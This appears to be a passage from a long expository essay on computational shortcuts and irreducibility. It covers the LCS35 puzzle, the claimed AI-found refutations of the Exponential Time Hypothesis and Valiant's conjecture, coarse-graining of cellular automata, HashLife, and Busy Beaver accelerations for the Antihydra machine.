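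Rivest himself had a shortcut. He had made n by multiplying two large secret primes, p and q, and anyone who knows them can use Euler's theorem. For an odd n of this kind, powers of 2 modulo n depend only on the remainder of the exponent after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, take n = 7 × 11 = 77 and 20 squarings, which give 2 to the power 2²⁰. Here (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves remainder 16 when divided by 60. The answer is therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 modulo 77, which is 9. For the real puzzle, this method takes about 2,100 squarings instead of 80 trillion.

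So LCS35 always had a shortcut for anyone who knew the factors, and the puzzle depended on nobody else finding them. Nobody has proved that every shortcut requires the factors. Anyone claiming that a process has no shortcut should therefore specify what the predictor is allowed to know. How long a simulation will take is a separate question. Nobody found a public shortcut to LCS35, but it was still solved about 15 years early.

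### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis claimed

A much more widely trusted belief, about the hardness of 3-SAT, was overturned in October 2026. The input to 3-SAT is a list of clauses about n true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", with at most three variables in each clause. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause.

Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, John D. Cook (2026) gives the example of a faster algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Its running time grows like 1.618ⁿ, which is about 8 × 10²⁰ for 100 variables. Since 1.618ⁿ is about 2^(0.694n), the algorithm reduces the constant in the exponent from 1 to 0.694.

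The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, implies that improvements of this kind have a limit. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states ETH as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the formula. Refuting ETH therefore requires an algorithm that achieves this running time for every c > 0, however small.

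Researchers used ETH to derive lower bounds for hundreds of other problems. Anthropic said that more than 800 papers relied on it, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. But in an AFP interview, published by Hong Kong's The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT recalled that he had been a prominent sceptic of ETH.

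### How the refutation works

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October, a few hours apart. Both companies dated their proofs to 16 October. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms count the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any, in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. But the fraction shrinks slowly. With natural logarithms, it is 0.71 for a million variables, 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.16 for 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

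Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with an example small enough to check by hand. If the variables fell into two groups with no clause connecting them, one could count the solutions for each group and multiply the counts. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm alters the clauses by an amount T. The formula is unchanged at T = 0 and splits into unconnected groups at certain other values of T.

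The clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃" share the variable x₂. Each variable is 1 if true and 0 if false, and five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both clauses. We replace x₂, in the second clause only, with the mixture (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. We then score each clause 1 if it is satisfied and 0 if not, extend the scores to mixtures by the usual algebra, multiply the two scores for each assignment, and add up the products. The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "x₃ or x₃", so the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₃} are separate. They have three solutions and one solution, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Following the line, which has slope −2, from T = 1 back to T = 0 gives 5, the correct count for the original formula, without counting its solutions directly.

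Real formulas produce curves of high degree, so the algorithm needs several values of T, along with slopes and higher rates of change at each. The groups also remain connected through a few summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group, and the algorithm has to go through every combination of summary values. Much of the proof consists of keeping the work for both well below 2ⁿ at the same time. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, described in an appendix, that combines tables of numbers along a network.

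Anthropic's algorithm also turns the formula into a network of tables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm rewrites the network as a sum of simpler networks, each with a plus or minus sign, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the procedure on the result.

### How far the refutation has been checked

Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a deduction. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI completed its Lean check the day after its model found the proof. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but that bound still refutes ETH. A Lean check almost rules out errors in the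 reasoning, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to organise an independent examination. They asked OpenAI for all its raw data and said that their participation was not a certification. The examination was still under way when UC San Diego described it publicly on 19 November, and Eurasia Review reports no verdict.

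Other researchers have produced shorter proofs. On the day of the announcements, Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's argument, which gives a separate algorithm for every constant c, as a refutation requires. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (John Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof in late November, which they call elementary and self-contained. They say the main ideas are their own but that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions and formalise sketches. Many specialists can read an 18-page argument in full, which is more useful here than another machine check. Brunner and colleagues, complexity theorists mostly at MIT, already treat ETH as false. Given the two separate algorithms, the Lean proofs and the shorter arguments, this is sensible even without a verdict from the reviewers.

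### Subexponential is not fast

None of this helps solve 3-SAT problems in practice. The O in OpenAI's bound leaves out a constant that the preprint doesn't state. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant were 3, the general bound would beat trying every assignment only for formulas with more than about 10¹²⁶ variables. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. They also extracted the constants from the proof in the appendix and found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no gain until the total number of variables and clauses is more than a billion digits long when written in binary.

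Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best existing methods, which is a stricter test than comparing it with trying every assignment. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, he lowered the crossover point, the size at which the algorithm becomes faster, from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰, or around 10¹²⁶. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates that the number of variables at the crossover point would take billions of binary digits to write. He also argues that algorithms of this type cannot have a small crossover point, whatever their constants. He is the preprint's only author and wrote it with Anthropic's own models, so these figures need independent checking, though they are consistent with Dias and Lima's on the scale of the problem.

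The theoretical consequences are milder than the headlines suggested. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports Daniel Lokshtanov's estimate that around 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination. Lokshtanov is at UC Santa Barbara. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds survive in slightly weaker form if one replaces ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm running in time 2^(n^c) for any c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent, n log log n / √log n, eventually exceeds n^c for every such c.

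Some conclusions did reverse. Cluster Editing is the problem of deciding whether adding or removing at most k links can turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Under ETH, no algorithm could solve it in time subexponential in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now derives such an algorithm from the faster ones for 3-SAT. For some other problems, the refutation brings no known benefit. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples in which the solution must be connected. The natural way to write connectedness as clauses takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the gain.

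### What the refutation means for irreducible processes

ETH had survived 27 years of attempts to refute it, by a much larger community than has ever worked on rule 30. The evidence that rule 30 has no shortcut is of the same kind, so we should trust it less than we might have before October 2026. Conditional proofs also deserve another look, since the Cluster Editing result depended on ETH. Neary and Woods's theorem about rule 110 still stands, but its implications for parallel computing similarly depend on P ≠ NC.

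However, the claim that failed was a precise one about a rate of growth. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, or even one whose running time has n^0.99 in the exponent. A long failed search is decent evidence against an enormous shortcut but poor evidence against a slight one, which is another reason to state how large a saving would refute a claim.

The comparison is also limited because 3-SAT is a search and running rule 30 from a given row is not. The new algorithms save time by sharing work between the 2ⁿ candidates in a 3-SAT problem, each of which is easy to check on its own. Rule 30 produces only one history from a given row, and each row depends on the one before, so there are no other candidates to share work with. The refutation is more relevant to backward questions, such as whether any starting row leads to a given pattern after t steps, because those are searches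 that one can write as 3-SAT problems.

### Proofs that some shortcuts do not exist

A month later the same two companies claimed results in the opposite direction, about algebraic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions and multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) describes an earlier proof by Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas that some problems are hard for circuits with a restricted pattern of alternating additions and multiplications. The general case remained open.

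The standard example compares two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of products that each take one entry from every row and column, and they differ only in the signs of the products. A 30 × 30 table has about 2.7 × 10³² products. The determinant's signs make it possible to compute it by eliminating entries row by row, which takes only about 9,000 multiplications. Nobody knew a comparable method for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. In his terms, VP, the class of polynomials that small circuits can compute, differs from VNP, a class that contains VP and also includes the permanent.

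OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November (Root.cz, 2026). If the proofs are right, circuits for the permanent must eventually outgrow every fixed polynomial in the size of the table. This would be a stronger result than the time hierarchy theorem in one respect, because it rules out a shortcut of a certain size for a natural function rather than one constructed to be hard. It is also narrower, since it covers only methods that build the formula by arithmetic. Eurasia Review notes that it leaves P versus NP open, because a program that only has to answer "yes" or "no" need not compute the whole formula.

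Anthropic's proof has passed three independently written checking programs, but Root.cz found no public record of a full review by mathematicians. Eurasia Review notes that a Lean check of the main separation does not necessarily cover every numerical bound in the papers. The claims therefore deserve somewhat less confidence than the refutation of ETH, for which people have already written shorter proofs.

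OpenAI followed on 24 November with two results that each combine a shortcut with a proof of its limit. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations. OpenAI claims a method whose exponent is 2.25 and a proof that no arithmetic method has a smaller one. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, this means about 5.6 million operations instead of a billion. The other result concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The classic fast algorithm takes about n log n operations. OpenAI claims to have reduced this to about n√(log n) and to have proved that no circuit that only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants can achieve a lower rate of growth. For a signal of about a million values, the new method would reduce the number of operations by a factor of roughly 4.5, ignoring constants.

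## Finding a coarser description that can be predicted

Even when nobody knows a shortcut for predicting every detail of a process, there may be one for predicting a coarser description of it. Physicists look for such descriptions by coarse-graining, which means grouping cells and steps into larger units and describing only the units. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried this systematically on the 256 elementary cellular automata. They accepted a coarse description only if it was exactly right for every starting row.

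### The procedure

For a given rule A, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a block size N and cut the row into blocks of N cells, called supercells. With two colours, a block has 2^N possible states.
2. For every combination of three neighbouring blocks, run A for N steps and record the new state of the middle block. Three blocks are enough, because an influence travels at most N cells in N steps. The resulting table loses no information.
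3. Choose a projection P, which gives each block state a colour. At least two block states must get the same colour, and this is where detail disappears.
4. Check whether the new colour of the middle block depends only on the old colours of the three blocks. If it does, the colours define a coarse rule B. If it doesn't, try another P or another N.

Write A^N(x₁, x₂, x₃) for the state of the middle block after N steps of A. The condition is then

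P(A^N(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃)) for all block states x₁, x₂ and x₃.

Running A for N steps and then projecting gives the same coarse row as projecting first and then running B once. By repetition, this holds for any number of coarse steps, so anyone who only wants the coarse row can project the starting row and run B from there.

### Rule 146 by hand

Rule 146 produces random-looking patterns. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour were 111, 100 or 001 at the previous step (1 means black), and white otherwise. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with a single cell, black if the block was 111 and white otherwise.

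To find the coarse rule, we need to know when a block will be all black three steps later. Three adjacent black cells depend on five cells in the row before, and the first three of those must be 111, 100 or 001. Suppose they are 100. The next overlapping triple then starts with 00, so it must be 001, and the triple after that starts with 01. But no triple starting with 01 produces a black cell. This also rules out 001, because the next triple would start with 01. So the first three cells must be 111, and the other two must then be black as well.

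Three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells one step earlier, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. A three-cell block is therefore all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black at the start. The coarse rule makes a cell black only when it and both its neighbours are black, which is rule 128.

Unlike rule 146, rule 128 has an obvious formula: a cell is black after t steps if the 2t + 1 cells centred on it were all black at the start. Checking whether 6,003 starting cells are all black is therefore enough to tell whether a block of rule 146 will be all black after 3,000 steps. Running rule 146 to get the same answer takes about nine million cell updates.

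The coarse rule loses nearly all other detail. When Israeli and Goldenfeld altered a block in the starting row without changing its projected colour, the effects spread through the fine pattern without limit, but the coarse rows stayed identical. The forecast also soon becomes uninformative, because almost every block is white. If fair coin tosses set the starting row, the chance that a given block is all black after 30 steps is 1 in 2⁶³, or about one in 10¹⁹. Once no three adjacent cells are black, rule 146 behaves exactly like rule 18, because the two rules differ only in their output for 111, and the coarse description shows all of this activity as white blocks.

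### Coarse rules that are as hard as the original

A coarse rule may also lack a shortcut. With blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced the 64 block states of rule 110 to 63 colours by merging two states whose difference does not affect the next coarse step, whatever the neighbouring blocks contain. A row of the 63-colour automaton therefore determines the exact row of rule 110 six steps later. Anyone with a shortcut for the coarse automaton could jump far ahead and then recover the full rule 110 row with one more look-up, so the coarse rule is as hard to predict as rule 110 itself. Larger blocks allow more merging (with blocks of twelve cells, 1,131 of the 4,096 states disappear), but the same argument applies.

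A coarse rule can be easier to predict than the original only if the projection discards details that affect the later fine pattern, as the projection of rule 146 does. Even universal automata can have such a coarse rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, give a contrived example in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The combined automaton is universal, but ignoring the letters leaves only rule 128.

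A better example is the 14-colour universal automaton built by Albert and Culik. Their construction leaves some entries in the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld set these to leave the cell unchanged. Grouping the cells into blocks of two then gives a four-colour coarse version in which nothing ever changes. It shows the permanent positions of three kinds of structure, but not the more complicated activity around them.

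### How much the 240 successes mean

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes. They tried every two-colour projection for blocks of two, three and four cells. They also ran a second search, which starts by merging two block states and then makes any further merges the condition requires. They found no coarse version of the other 16 rules, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and colour-swapped copies.

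Some coarse-grainings satisfy the condition without describing anything, so the total of 240 is less impressive than it seems. If P gives every block the same colour, the equation holds for every rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld excluded these constant projections, but another uninformative kind passes their test.

The reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 is of this kind. It relies on the five-cell pattern 01010, which rule 110 can never produce. By the table for rule 110, 010 arises only from 11100. The pattern 01010 contains two copies of 010, the second starting two places after the first, so the fourth cell of the earlier row would have to be white for one copy and black for the other. If we group cells into blocks of five and project 01010 to black and every other block to white, every coarse cell is white after one coarse step, which is rule 0. The projection isn't constant, so the reduction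 counts as a success. Since Israeli and Goldenfeld equate irreducibility with undecidability, it also counts as a reducible version of an irreducible rule.

The same trick works for any rule that cannot produce some pattern, if the blocks are large enough to hold that pattern. Of the 256 elementary rules, 226 have such a pattern. Another 14 are sums modulo 2, such as rule 90, or colour-swapped versions of such sums, and these have coarse versions for algebraic reasons. Two steps of rule 90 make each cell the sum modulo 2 of the cells two places to its left and right. If we colour each pair of cells by its sum modulo 2, the pairs therefore follow rule 90 too.

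These two groups contain 240 rules, and the other 16 are exactly those for which no coarse-graining was found. Each of the 16 adds an outer neighbour, modulo 2, to an expression that contains the product of the other two cells. Because that neighbour can be chosen freely, every pattern has a possible predecessor, so the method that relies on a missing pattern fails. The product rules out the algebraic method. One could therefore coarse-grain 240 rules without finding an informative coarse law for any rule outside the 14 sums.

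Sornette and Osorio (2010) write in *Prediction* that even rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable from a suitable coarse-grained perspective. This overstates the case, because the only known predictable coarse versions of rule 110 concern patterns that stop appearing.

Some of the other coarse laws are informative. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld coloured each pair of cells by the number of cars in it: white for none, grey for one and black for two. The result is an exact three-colour automaton, in which white regions are empty road, black regions are traffic jams and grey regions are mostly free-flowing traffic. One should therefore judge a claimed coarse-graining by which questions P and B can be used to answer. Weeks, Polack and Stepney make this judgement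 more objective in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata* by using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

### What the search costs

A block of N cells has 2^(2^N) − 2 two-colour projections, leaving out the two constant ones, and each must satisfy 2^(3N) conditions. At a thousand projections a second, trying them all for a single rule takes about a minute with blocks of four cells and about 10²⁸ years with blocks of seven.

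Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, avoid most of this work by building the projection one block state at a time. Suppose we want a projection from rule 196 to rule 192 with blocks of two cells, and we begin by colouring 00 white and 01 black. Two steps of rule 196 turn the middle block of 00 01 00 into 01, which is black, but rule 192 turns a black cell between two white cells white. The algorithm therefore rejects all four projections that begin this way without trying colours for 10 and 11. It also fills in any colour that the earlier choices force.

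The last two columns of this table count the comparisons needed to search all pairs of elementary rules, after setting aside mirror images and colour swaps:

| Block size | Projections | Conditions for each | Trying every projection | Song and Grochow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 64 | 1.0 million | 0.73 million |
| 3 | 254 | 512 | 29 million | 8.0 million |
| 4 | 65,534 | 4,096 | 16.7 billion | 80 million |
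| 5 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 32,768 | not run | 685 million |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 262,144 | not run | 5.8 billion |

The better algorithm still needs eight to eleven times as many comparisons for each cell added to the block, but Song and Grochow completed the search for blocks of up to seven cells on an ordinary laptop. They found 56 coarse-grainings that the earlier map did not contain, all with blocks of five or six cells. In their list, 32 of the 56 lead only to the constant rules 0 and 255, so they merely reflect missing patterns. Another twelve lead to rule 204, which leaves every cell as it is, so the coarse law is that some feature of the row never changes.

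Twenty rules still had no two-colour coarse version. They were the original 16 and four others that Israeli and Goldenfeld had coarse-grained by using larger blocks on a supercomputer. Song and Grochow left open whether the 16 can be coarse-grained at all. No known method can settle this for every block size at once, and a failed search up to size seven is weak evidence about larger blocks, such as size twenty.

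They also asked how hard the search is in principle. It belongs to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. If it is among the hardest problems in that class, some brute-force searching is probably unavoidable. The search may be easier than those problems, because the growth in the table is fairly mild.

There is some reason to expect larger blocks to succeed more often. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a valid two-colour projection for only about one in 16 million random four-colour automata. But when they made four-colour automata by grouping the cells of elementary rules in pairs, about a third had one. The grouped automata did better because all 64 entries in their rule tables follow from the eight entries of the original rule, while a random table has no such structure. As the block size N grows, the table gets much larger but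 still follows from the same eight entries, so it becomes more regular. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that this regularity makes almost every automaton coarse-grainable at a large enough scale.

Their experiments with automata of up to 32 colours, including one that allowed only projections with as many black states as white, support the conjecture. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, also found that the ratio of coarse-grainable to resistant elementary rules rises strongly with block size. But missing patterns alone would produce such a rise, because a larger block is more likely to contain a missing pattern, so the rise is little evidence of how common informative laws are.

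The search for a coarse rule has to be done only once, because the rule works for every starting row and any number of steps. A long search can therefore be worthwhile for someone who has many forecasts to make. For a single forecast, running the original rule often takes less computation than the search.

### Why coarse laws exist

Physicists found the gas law and the equations of fluid flow without trying 2^(2^N) projections, so there should be some reason why coarse laws can be found. There are two competing explanations.

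In Wolfram's account, a coarse law is a piece of reducible structure within an otherwise irreducible process. His phrase "pockets of reducibility" suggests this, and the black blocks of rule 146 fit it well. Because of a specific feature of the rule table, the blocks shrink in the same way whatever surrounds them, so the random-looking detail plays no part in the law.

Jonathan Gorard, who worked on Wolfram's project to derive physics from simple rules, used to regard general relativity and quantum mechanics as examples of computational reducibility. In The Last Theory's podcast episode *Why I changed my mind about computational irreducibility with Jonathan Gorard*, he says he now regards them as consequences of irreducibility. On this view, the underlying detail is so scrambled that it behaves like randomness and averages out.

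This argument is modeled on the theory of gases, in which physicists derive the equations of fluid flow without following individual molecules. They assume molecular chaos, meaning that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are unrelated. This gives the Boltzmann equation, which describes how many molecules have each velocity in each place, and a further approximation gives the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow. The assumption is strictly false, because earlier collisions have linked the molecules' velocities. It works because the links are so intricate that they have almost no effect on averages.

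Rules 90 and 30, each started from one black cell, show why irreducible detail might help in finding a predictable average. Rule 90 has an exact formula for every cell, but the share of black cells in its rows never settles. Row 1,048,575 contains 1,048,576 black cells, about half of the row, and the next row contains two. Rule 30's centre column has no known formula, but its share of black cells appears to be steady, staying very close to half as far as anyone has counted.

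However, irreducibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for averaging to work. If coin tosses set the starting row, rule 90, which is reducible, also keeps the share of black cells near half, because the randomness comes from that row. Rule 110 is universal, but its moving structures keep their shape and carry information over long distances, so its detail does not behave like coin tosses. Gorard's explanation therefore works only if the detail is scrambled as well as irreducible.

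If Wolfram's explanation is right, coarse laws will be found wherever the rules happen to have some special structure, and each process has to be searched separately. Such a law can be exact, and can hold even for small blocks and for starting states chosen to break it. If Gorard's is right, coarse laws should be common in large systems whose detail is well scrambled. They will be approximate, with relative errors that shrink as the system grows, and they will fail for specially prepared starting states. For example, a gas that had spread out from one corner of a room would gather there again if the velocity of every molecule were reversed.

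The expectations differ for Rule 30, and results so far fit Gorard's better. Searches have not found an exact coarse rule, but the share of black cells is predictable when the starting row is random. Israeli and Goldenfeld's method could not have found this law because it has exceptions, such as the all-white row, which stays white.

But the law for rule 30 gives very little information, since its forecast is one half at every step, whatever happened before. Fluid equations are more useful because collisions conserve mass, momentum and energy, so the averages at one moment constrain the averages at the next. Rule 184 similarly conserves the number of cars, which is why its density is worth tracking. Conservation laws are reducible structure in Wolfram's sense. Explaining why fluids are predictable therefore seems to require both scrambling, which lets one ignore the individual molecules,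 and conservation, which leaves something to predict.

A forecaster can test which kind of law a coarse description follows by running the process from several starting states that share the same coarse description but differ in detail. If the law is exact, every run gives the same coarse outcome. If it is statistical, the outcomes are nearly the same, and their relative scatter shrinks as the system gets larger. If the outcomes differ widely however large the system is, the coarse description omits something that affects the outcome, and the forecaster needs either a different projection or the full simulation.

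## Finding exact rules that skip many steps

A full simulation can skip steps when the same arrangement of cells keeps recurring. The program works out the arrangement's future once, stores it and looks it up the next time. Unlike a coarse rule, this loses no detail. *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (Gosper, 1984) describes such a program, now called HashLife, for Conway's Game of Life.

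### HashLife

In Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Influence spreads at most one cell per generation. An 8 × 8 square therefore determines what its central 4 × 4 square will contain two generations later, whatever lies outside. In general, a square 2ⁿ cells wide determines what its central square, half as wide, will contain 2ⁿ⁻² generations later. Gosper calls this later central square the result. For a 256 × 256 square, the result is 64 generations ahead.

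HashLife works like this:

1. It stores each square as references to its four quadrants, each quadrant as references to its own quadrants, and so on down to single cells.
2. It stores identical squares only once, wherever and whenever they occur. An empty grid 2³² cells wide takes just 33 stored squares, one of each size.
3. The first time it needs a square's result, it computes the result from those of half-width squares and stores it. After that it looks the result up.

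For a 16 × 16 square, the third step begins with nine overlapping 8 × 8 squares. Their results are nine 4 × 4 squares, two generations ahead, which fill the central 12 × 12 cells. The program regroups these into four overlapping 8 × 8 squares and takes their results, which fill the central 8 × 8 cells four generations ahead. A new square needs the results of thirteen half-width squares, many of which may already be stored.

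In a repetitive pattern, only a few squares of each size are new, so doubling the width adds only a little work but doubles the number of generations the program can jump. In *An Algorithm for Compressing Space and Time* (2006), Rokicki ran a pattern called the breeder for a trillion generations in less than a second. By then the pattern had about 1.3 × 10²¹ live cells. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so forty doublings are enough.

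HashLife's speedup depends on how often squares repeat. There are only 65,536 possible 4 × 4 squares, so they soon recur in any large pattern, but there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible 8 × 8 squares. If we set a trillion cells by coin toss and cut them into 8 × 8 squares, the 15.6 billion squares should contain only about seven matching pairs. On such a pattern, HashLife does nearly all the work of an ordinary simulation, plus the work of storing and searching. Rokicki found it slower than a conventional program early in most runs.

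Disorder in Life often dies down, however. Gosper tested a moving pattern that leaves debris behind it. The debris interacted irregularly at first, but once it settled into oscillation, the simulation's speed doubled every two or three minutes, without anyone having to specify that the pattern had become regular. But since Life is universal, no method can give such a speedup for every pattern.

### Busy Beaver machines

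A stored result in HashLife applies to one particular square, while researchers working on the Busy Beaver problem rely on rules with variables, which can each cover infinitely many cases.

In 1962, Tibor Radó posed the problem of finding BB(n), the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, can take before halting if it starts on a tape of 0s. Some of these machines run forever and don't count. BB(2) is 6, BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107. An online collaboration called bbchallenge proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870.

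If we knew BB(n), we could find out whether any n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will. A program that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. To find BB(n) for a single n, researchers have to determine when each n-state machine halts or prove that it never does. They call a machine whose status is still unknown a holdout.

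Some six-state machines halt, but only after far too many steps to simulate one at a time. One former record holder runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that following this machine requires a simulator that can prove rules about it and then find the remainders when numbers far too long to write down are divided by 3. The simulator finds these remainders using Euler's work on powers, which Rivest also used for his private shortcut to LCS35.

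The rules in such a simulator are accelerations, which are proved rules that replace many steps of a program with one, without loss. For instance, suppose a machine in state A, on reading a 1, leaves the 1 in place, moves right and stays in state A. It will then cross any block of s ones in s steps. A simulator can move the head to the far end of the block at once and add s to the step count.

### Antihydra

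Antihydra is a six-state machine that a contributor known as mxdys singled out in June 2024. Another contributor, Racheline, soon found rules that accelerate it. Write A(a, b) for a tape that contains a ones, a single 0 and then b ones, with the head in state E just to the right of the last 1 and only 0s elsewhere. For b of at least 2, the rules are:

- If b is even, A(a, b) becomes A(a + 2, 3b/2 + 2).
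- If b is odd and a is at least 1, A(a, b) becomes A(a − 1, (3b + 3)/2).
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* proves exact rules by following the head back and forth. Each round trip removes two 1s to the left of the head and adds three to its right, so the block of 1s grows by about half. A trip that starts with r 1s on the right takes 2r + 12 steps. Starting from A(2, 8), for example, the machine makes three round trips of 12, 18 and 24 steps. Another 57 steps rearrange the tape into A(4, 14), so the rule replaces 111 steps with one move.

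The machine reaches A(0, 4) eleven steps after starting on a blank tape. In the following table, n is the second number plus 4:

| Configuration | n | Steps taken so far | Steps in the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(0, 4) | 8 | 11 | 47 |
| A(2, 8) | 12 | 58 | 111 |
| A(4, 14) | 18 | 169 | 250 |
| A(6, 23) | 27 | 419 | 500 |
| A(5, 36) | 40 | 919 | 1,209 |
| A(7, 56) | 60 | 2,128 | 2,713 |

Adding 4 makes the pattern simpler, so that each move replaces n with 3n/2, rounded down if n is odd. The first number rises by 2 when n is even and falls by 1 when n is odd. The number of steps in a move is roughly proportional to n², so it grows about 2.25-fold with each move. The hundredth move alone covers about 3 × 10³⁶ steps, which would take around 10²⁰ years at a billion steps a second.

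Greg Kuperberg wrote code that speeds up the moves themselves. It uses the fact that the last t binary digits of n determine whether it is even or odd at each of the next t moves. If n = 2ᵗq + r, where r is the remainder, then t moves turn n into 3ᵗq plus the result of applying t moves to r. For example, 27 = 4 × 6 + 3, so two moves give 9 × 6 = 54 plus the result for 3, which goes to 4 and then to 6. The total is 60, as in the table. The code saves time by running the moves only on the short number r and using fast multiplication for the rest.

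Finding Antihydra's tape after 10¹⁰⁰ steps therefore takes only about 280 moves, plus some smaller rules for the steps left over. But whether it ever halts was still unsolved in late October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki. The rules make it quick to find what the machine does by any given time, but proving that it never halts would require a proof that the first number never runs out.

Enthusiasts have followed it for 2³⁸ moves, or about 275 billion, and the first number now exceeds 137 billion. If the even and odd values of n behaved like fair coin tosses, we could calculate the chance that the first number will ever run out. Let p be the chance that it ever drops to one below its present value. Half the time it falls by 1 on the next move. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3, which has probability p³. So p = 1/2 + p³/2, and the relevant solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about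 0.618. To halt now, the machine would need more than 137 billion of these drops, each with probability 0.618, so the chance would be about 1 in 10 to the power 28.7 billion.

This is strong evidence that Antihydra runs forever, but the values of n follow a fixed rule rather than being random, and nobody has proved that the even and odd values are balanced enough. The difficulty is similar to that of the Collatz conjecture. Brubaker reports in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* that, because of this machine, researchers don't expect to determine BB(6) any time soon.

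Acceleration can show that a machine halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki, a contributor called prurq showed in October 2026 that a machine with two states and five symbols halts after about 10¹⁹⁸ steps. If a machine never halts, someone still has to prove it, however fast the simulation runs.

### A system that finds accelerations

People found the rules for Antihydra by studying its behaviour. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, automated this kind of work at Google DeepMind, using the company's Gemini language models. Their system has four stages:

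1. Pattern detection. A program runs the machine for 5 million steps and compresses each tape into repeated blocks, so that 11011111111 becomes 1²01⁸. It then ignores the exponents and collects all the tapes that have the same sequence of blocks, head position and state. The 100 most common patterns go on to the next stage.
2. Conjecture. Gemini receives examples of how the exponents change from one appearance of a pattern to the next, and writes a short Python function to predict the change. It can also start the machine on tapes of its own choosing. Only functions that predict every recorded change correctly go on.
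3. Informal proof. Gemini writes a proof of each rule in ordinary mathematical language, then grades it and revises it up to a fixed number of times.
4. Proof in Lean. A group of Gemini agents turns the argument into a proof that a computer can check. They may correct the rules, but they can't change the definition of the machine.

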